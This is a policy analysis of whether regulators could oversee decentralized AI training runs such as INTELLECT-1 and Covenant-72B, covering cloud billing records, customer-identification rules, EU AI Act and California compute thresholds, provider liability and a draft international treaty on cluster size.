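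Kembery, writing in 2024, had very little decentralized training to observe. The marketplace Akash offered 85 A100s, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Kembery still assumed that enforcement would be difficult, because stopping a model trained with DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind method, would mean acting against 256 entities in different places. The number seems to come from the parts of the model that DiPaCo trains separately. One company can train all 256 parts on its own machines, so the number of parts is little evidence of the number of owners.

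The most recent of these studies, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), considers a different scenario, in which a single wealthy developer hides its training from regulators. It uses Covenant-72B's published results to calibrate a simulation, and finds that developers could evade rules based only on cluster size unless regulators add other measures, such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection. Covenant-72B's technical results are useful for the simulation regardless of who took part in the run. But a developer that hides its machines is in a very different position from an organiser that publishes instructions for strangers to join.

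### What the landlord can see

The observed runs were quite concentrated. INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 nodes, and Covenant-72B averaged about 24 active peers. The sponsors of INTELLECT-1 mostly rented their servers, and many of Covenant-72B's peers probably did too. Companies that rent out servers keep records for billing.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. Companies can also suspend accounts, and often do so for ordinary commercial reasons. For INTELLECT-1, an investigator could have started with Prime Intellect, whose platform handled most of the rentals. Its records would probably have led to the sponsors' payment details and the companies that owned the servers.

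Software can also help to recognise AI training. The review cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody was trying to hide anything in those tests, and accuracy falls when a run is split between providers.

Electricity use would have been a poor clue. INTELLECT-1's GPUs drew at most about 78 kilowatts, or about 1,900 kilowatt-hours a day. That is roughly half the 3,600 that the review gives for BLOOM, a large model trained in 2022. Across eight data centres, the maximum draw averages about 10 kilowatts each, which would be hard to distinguish from the power used by other customers' servers. A bill for eight H100s running around the clock for six weeks is much easier to notice.

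Billing records have limits too. Prime Intellect may have known who was behind the handles on INTELLECT-1's list, but the cloud companies may have known only Prime Intellect. Covenant-72B had no reseller that everyone had to use, so a regulator would have had to ask many cloud companies whether they had a customer running the software. Peers who owned their servers would not have appeared in any cloud company's records.

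The runs also crossed borders. INTELLECT-1 used data centres in five countries, so any one of those countries' governments would have needed help from the other four to get all the records, and some might not have cooperated readily.

Each cloud company also sees only its own part of a run. One INTELLECT-1 server training without a break for 42 days would have performed about 1.2 × 10²² operations (eight GPUs at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second). This is a fifth of the whole run's total and about a thousandth of the EU's threshold for the riskiest models. The review describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. This server would not have triggered a warning at any reasonable fraction.

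To see the whole run, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues describe this sharing as necessary but largely missing. It has drawbacks, because the records contain commercial secrets and most of the customers have nothing to do with AI training. Kembery doubts that decentralized marketplaces would agree to check their customers, since privacy is part of what they sell.

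### Customer identification in the United States

Several policy researchers want cloud companies to follow "know your customer" rules like those that require banks to check who their customers are. The United States came close to having such rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their services to train large models.

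*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these as requirements that the order imposed, and treats them as a working precedent. This slightly overstates their status, because the order only told the Commerce Department to write the rules. The department had proposed them but not made them final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2026 the review still rated customer identification as a near-term possibility, one step below the tools it considered ready for use. It identifies no technical obstacle for a single company, but a customer turned away by one provider can go to another, possibly abroad.

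Even if the rules had been finished, they would have only partly covered these runs. They concerned foreign customers, so a sponsor in Texas could have stayed anonymous. To identify INTELLECT-1's other sponsors, the rules would have had to cover resellers like Prime Intellect as well as the companies that owned the servers.

The revoked order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, a threshold clearly meant for giant data centres. INTELLECT-1's GPUs had a combined theoretical maximum of 1.1 × 10¹⁷, about 900 times less, so a run of this size would have been outside the reporting rules even if every chip had been in one room.

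### How the runs compare with legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act treats models differently according to how much computing went into them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates text usually counts as "general-purpose" if training it took more than 10²³ operations, and its developer then has duties such as documentation. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it against theft.

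California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold, applying to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman notes. It requires them to be open about their safety practices and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

| Run | Training operations | Share of EU general-purpose level (10²³) | Share of EU systemic-risk level (10²⁵) | Share of California level (10²⁶) |
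|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 31% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 60% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 290% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 480% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

INTELLECT-1 stays below the EU's lower level even counting the computation for attention, which brings its total to at most 7.7 × 10²². Covenant-72B is well above that level but would have needed 21 times as much training to reach the next one. That would have taken more than five years at its network's average speed.

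The lower level is only a guide. The European Commission writes that, in exceptional cases, a model above it can fall outside the rules because it can't perform a wide range of tasks competently. Consilience might qualify, because its score on a general knowledge test was no better than guessing. It would be much harder to argue that Covenant-72B, which scored 67% on the same test, isn't a general-purpose model. A model below the level can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

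These rules are in force, although lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the amended Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendments postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

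The systemic-risk threshold may change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it because dozens of models were about to exceed it. The Commission had not committed to a change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B's training compute was less than 1/200 of that.

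Regulators have had little to do with decentralized runs so far, mainly because the runs have been small. A company that trained Covenant-72B in its own data centre would have faced the same thresholds.

### Who answers for a model with many contributors

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. A provider is a person, company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away for free can also count as placing it on the market, if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. The provider does not have to be based in Europe.

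Under the European Commission's guidelines, the coordinator is usually the provider when a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The collaborative itself might be the provider instead, which the Commission says must be decided case by case. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

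On this reading, the organiser is responsible in most of the runs described here. Prime Intellect managed INTELLECT-1 and released it under its own name, so it would be the obvious provider if the model were covered. Covenant AI designed Covenant-72B, directed the training and published the result. Neither company can easily shift responsibility to the participants, however many there were. Hugging Face isn't the provider, because in an example in the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository remains responsible for it.

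Contributors seem fairly safe. The guidelines don't mention people who lend or rent computing power to a project, but someone who only pays for a server neither releases the model nor puts their name on it. Contributors' position would be less secure if a regulator decided that the collaborative itself was the provider. The guidelines don't explain who would then be responsible for the paperwork or any fine, and a group of pseudonymous peers has no director for the regulator to contact.

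A protocol can't be a provider in any ordinary sense, since the Act refers to persons, authorities, agencies and other bodies. An organisation run through a blockchain could arguably be an "other body", but a smart contract alone is just software. Regulators would more likely look for the people who maintain or profit from it.

For Covenant-72B, the duties would be modest. The Act exempts providers of freely licensed models from some of the documentation and from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training text. The exemption covers only models that the provider doesn't monetise. Covenant AI gave the model away but made about $10 million by selling its subnet tokens, and it is unclear whether that would count as monetising the model.

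The provider is harder to identify for Teutonic, the contest in which anonymous miners built on each other's models. It might be the last winner, as the developer; Jacob Steeves, as the coordinator; or the owner of the dendriteholdings account, as the publisher.

The guidelines help only a little with such a chain. Someone who modifies an existing model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original took. A winner who slightly improved the model late in the contest would probably have used far less. The coordinator would then be the natural person to hold responsible, if the contest counts as a collaborative. The question may not matter yet, because the finished model, with 8.6 billion parameters, would reach 10²³ operations only after about 1.9 trillion tokens of training, and no total for the contest is public.

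### A treaty that counts clusters

The strictest recent proposal would cover much smaller runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, which the United States and China would lead, countries would have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Scher and colleagues chose a limit that individuals rarely reach, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

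One node is close to this limit. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by the treaty's measure, which gives the following comparison:

| | Computing power, in H100s | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| One INTELLECT-1 node | 8 | 640 GB |
| One Covenant-72B peer | about 18 | about 1,440 GB |
| INTELLECT-1 at its peak | 112 | 8,960 GB |

A single Covenant-72B peer with the expected hardware would therefore have to be in a registered facility. An INTELLECT-1 node is half the limit, but that would rarely have exempted it from registration. Scher and colleagues count all chips in the same building together, so the data centres that rented out these nodes would almost certainly have been registered already.

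The draft also counts chips as one cluster, wherever they are, if they are "networked to perform workloads together". This would make all of INTELLECT-1 a single covered cluster. The rule would apply to gaming cards too, because the definition of AI chips can include hardware repurposed for AI. The GPUs in Pluralis-8B had a combined theoretical speed equal to about 40 H100s, of which the contributors supplied about 18. In principle, a few dozen people with gaming cards could together break the treaty while each owned far less than the limit. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to know which machines were working on the same model.

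Scher and colleagues would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B all fall between the two. (The draft says that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach the lower figure. This assumes that they run at their theoretical maximum. At the speed of INTELLECT-1's GPUs, it would take about 18 days.)

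Approval would be awkward for any decentralized run and close to impossible for a permissionless one. The treaty would require American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at "the training facility" and agree in writing before training began. INTELLECT-1 had up to eight facilities. Covenant AI could not have named its facilities in advance, because strangers joined throughout the run and didn't have to tell the company where their servers were. No article of the treaty bans permissionless training, but in practice the treaty would end such training at this scale.

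Nobody has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. But the proposal shows that a law could cover runs like these if governments wanted it to. The 10²³ threshold in EU law is already low enough to include Covenant-72B.

### Beyond reach, or safely within it

Regulators could have done something about the runs seen so far, though one who has read mainly about community-driven training could easily conclude otherwise. To control a run on fourteen rented servers, it might have been enough to write to Prime Intellect and a few cloud companies. Mueller's argument that control would require policing all computing infrastructure might apply to a network of a million home computers.

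The mistake could lead officials to leave ordinary powers unused because they assume there is nobody to contact. Or they might turn to far more intrusive measures, such as monitoring private computers or building off-switches into chips, when billing records could largely have solved the problem. Kryś and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments needn't intervene at all if decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and society has good defences against misuse.

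It would be just as wrong to assume that future runs will stay within reach because past ones did. Covenant-72B was already harder to reach than INTELLECT-1, and if owners of gaming cards supplied most of the computing power for a large run, there might be no cloud records to request.

The thresholds could also become less useful even if runs stayed the same size, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Kembery cites an estimate that the amount needed halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match the quality of a 10²⁵-operation model after about three years, or between two and five years across the range, while remaining far below the legal threshold. The leading models would have improved by then, but that wouldn't make this one less dangerous.

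If decentralized training kept growing 20-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has, a run would reach 10²⁵ operations about a year after Covenant-72B. There is little sign of such growth so far, since the later runs by Pluralis and the model that Teutonic's miners produced were smaller than Covenant-72B.

Governments may need to prepare before they know whether participants will mostly rent or own their machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that chips able to report or limit their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Rules on customer identification and shared billing records would be quicker, but they work only while most participants rent. The thresholds would not reveal a shift to ownership, because they are based on numbers of operations and chips, which can be the same whether participants rent or own.
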